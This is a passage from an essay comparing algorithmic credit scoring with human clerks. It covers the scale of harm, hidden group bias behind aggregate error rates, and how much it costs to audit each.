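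Scale is one point in their favour. A clerk who distrusts people from one district harms the customers who come to her desk, while a scoring system with the same fault harms customers of every company that uses it. People also roughly understand how other people go wrong. The registrar can guess that a tired doctor may be careless, but she has no similar experience to help her guess how a scoring formula fails.

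A high standard can also do harm. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 50 of every 1000 good customers, and a system that nobody can fully explain wrongly refuses 30. Banning the system would mean 20 more wrong refusals per 1000. That is a strong reason to allow it, unless the 30 are mostly people from one district, which nobody could tell from the total.

The dispute may have a different answer for each audit. The first should be equally demanding for a clerk and a computer, because CK has the same interest in a justified decision from either. For the second, it seems fair to consider how much work a check takes. Dun & Bradstreet could recalculate CK's score with a different address in a moment. To learn as much about a clerk, an auditor might have to invent hundreds of customers, which is worth doing when auditing a large employer but hardly for a single clerk.
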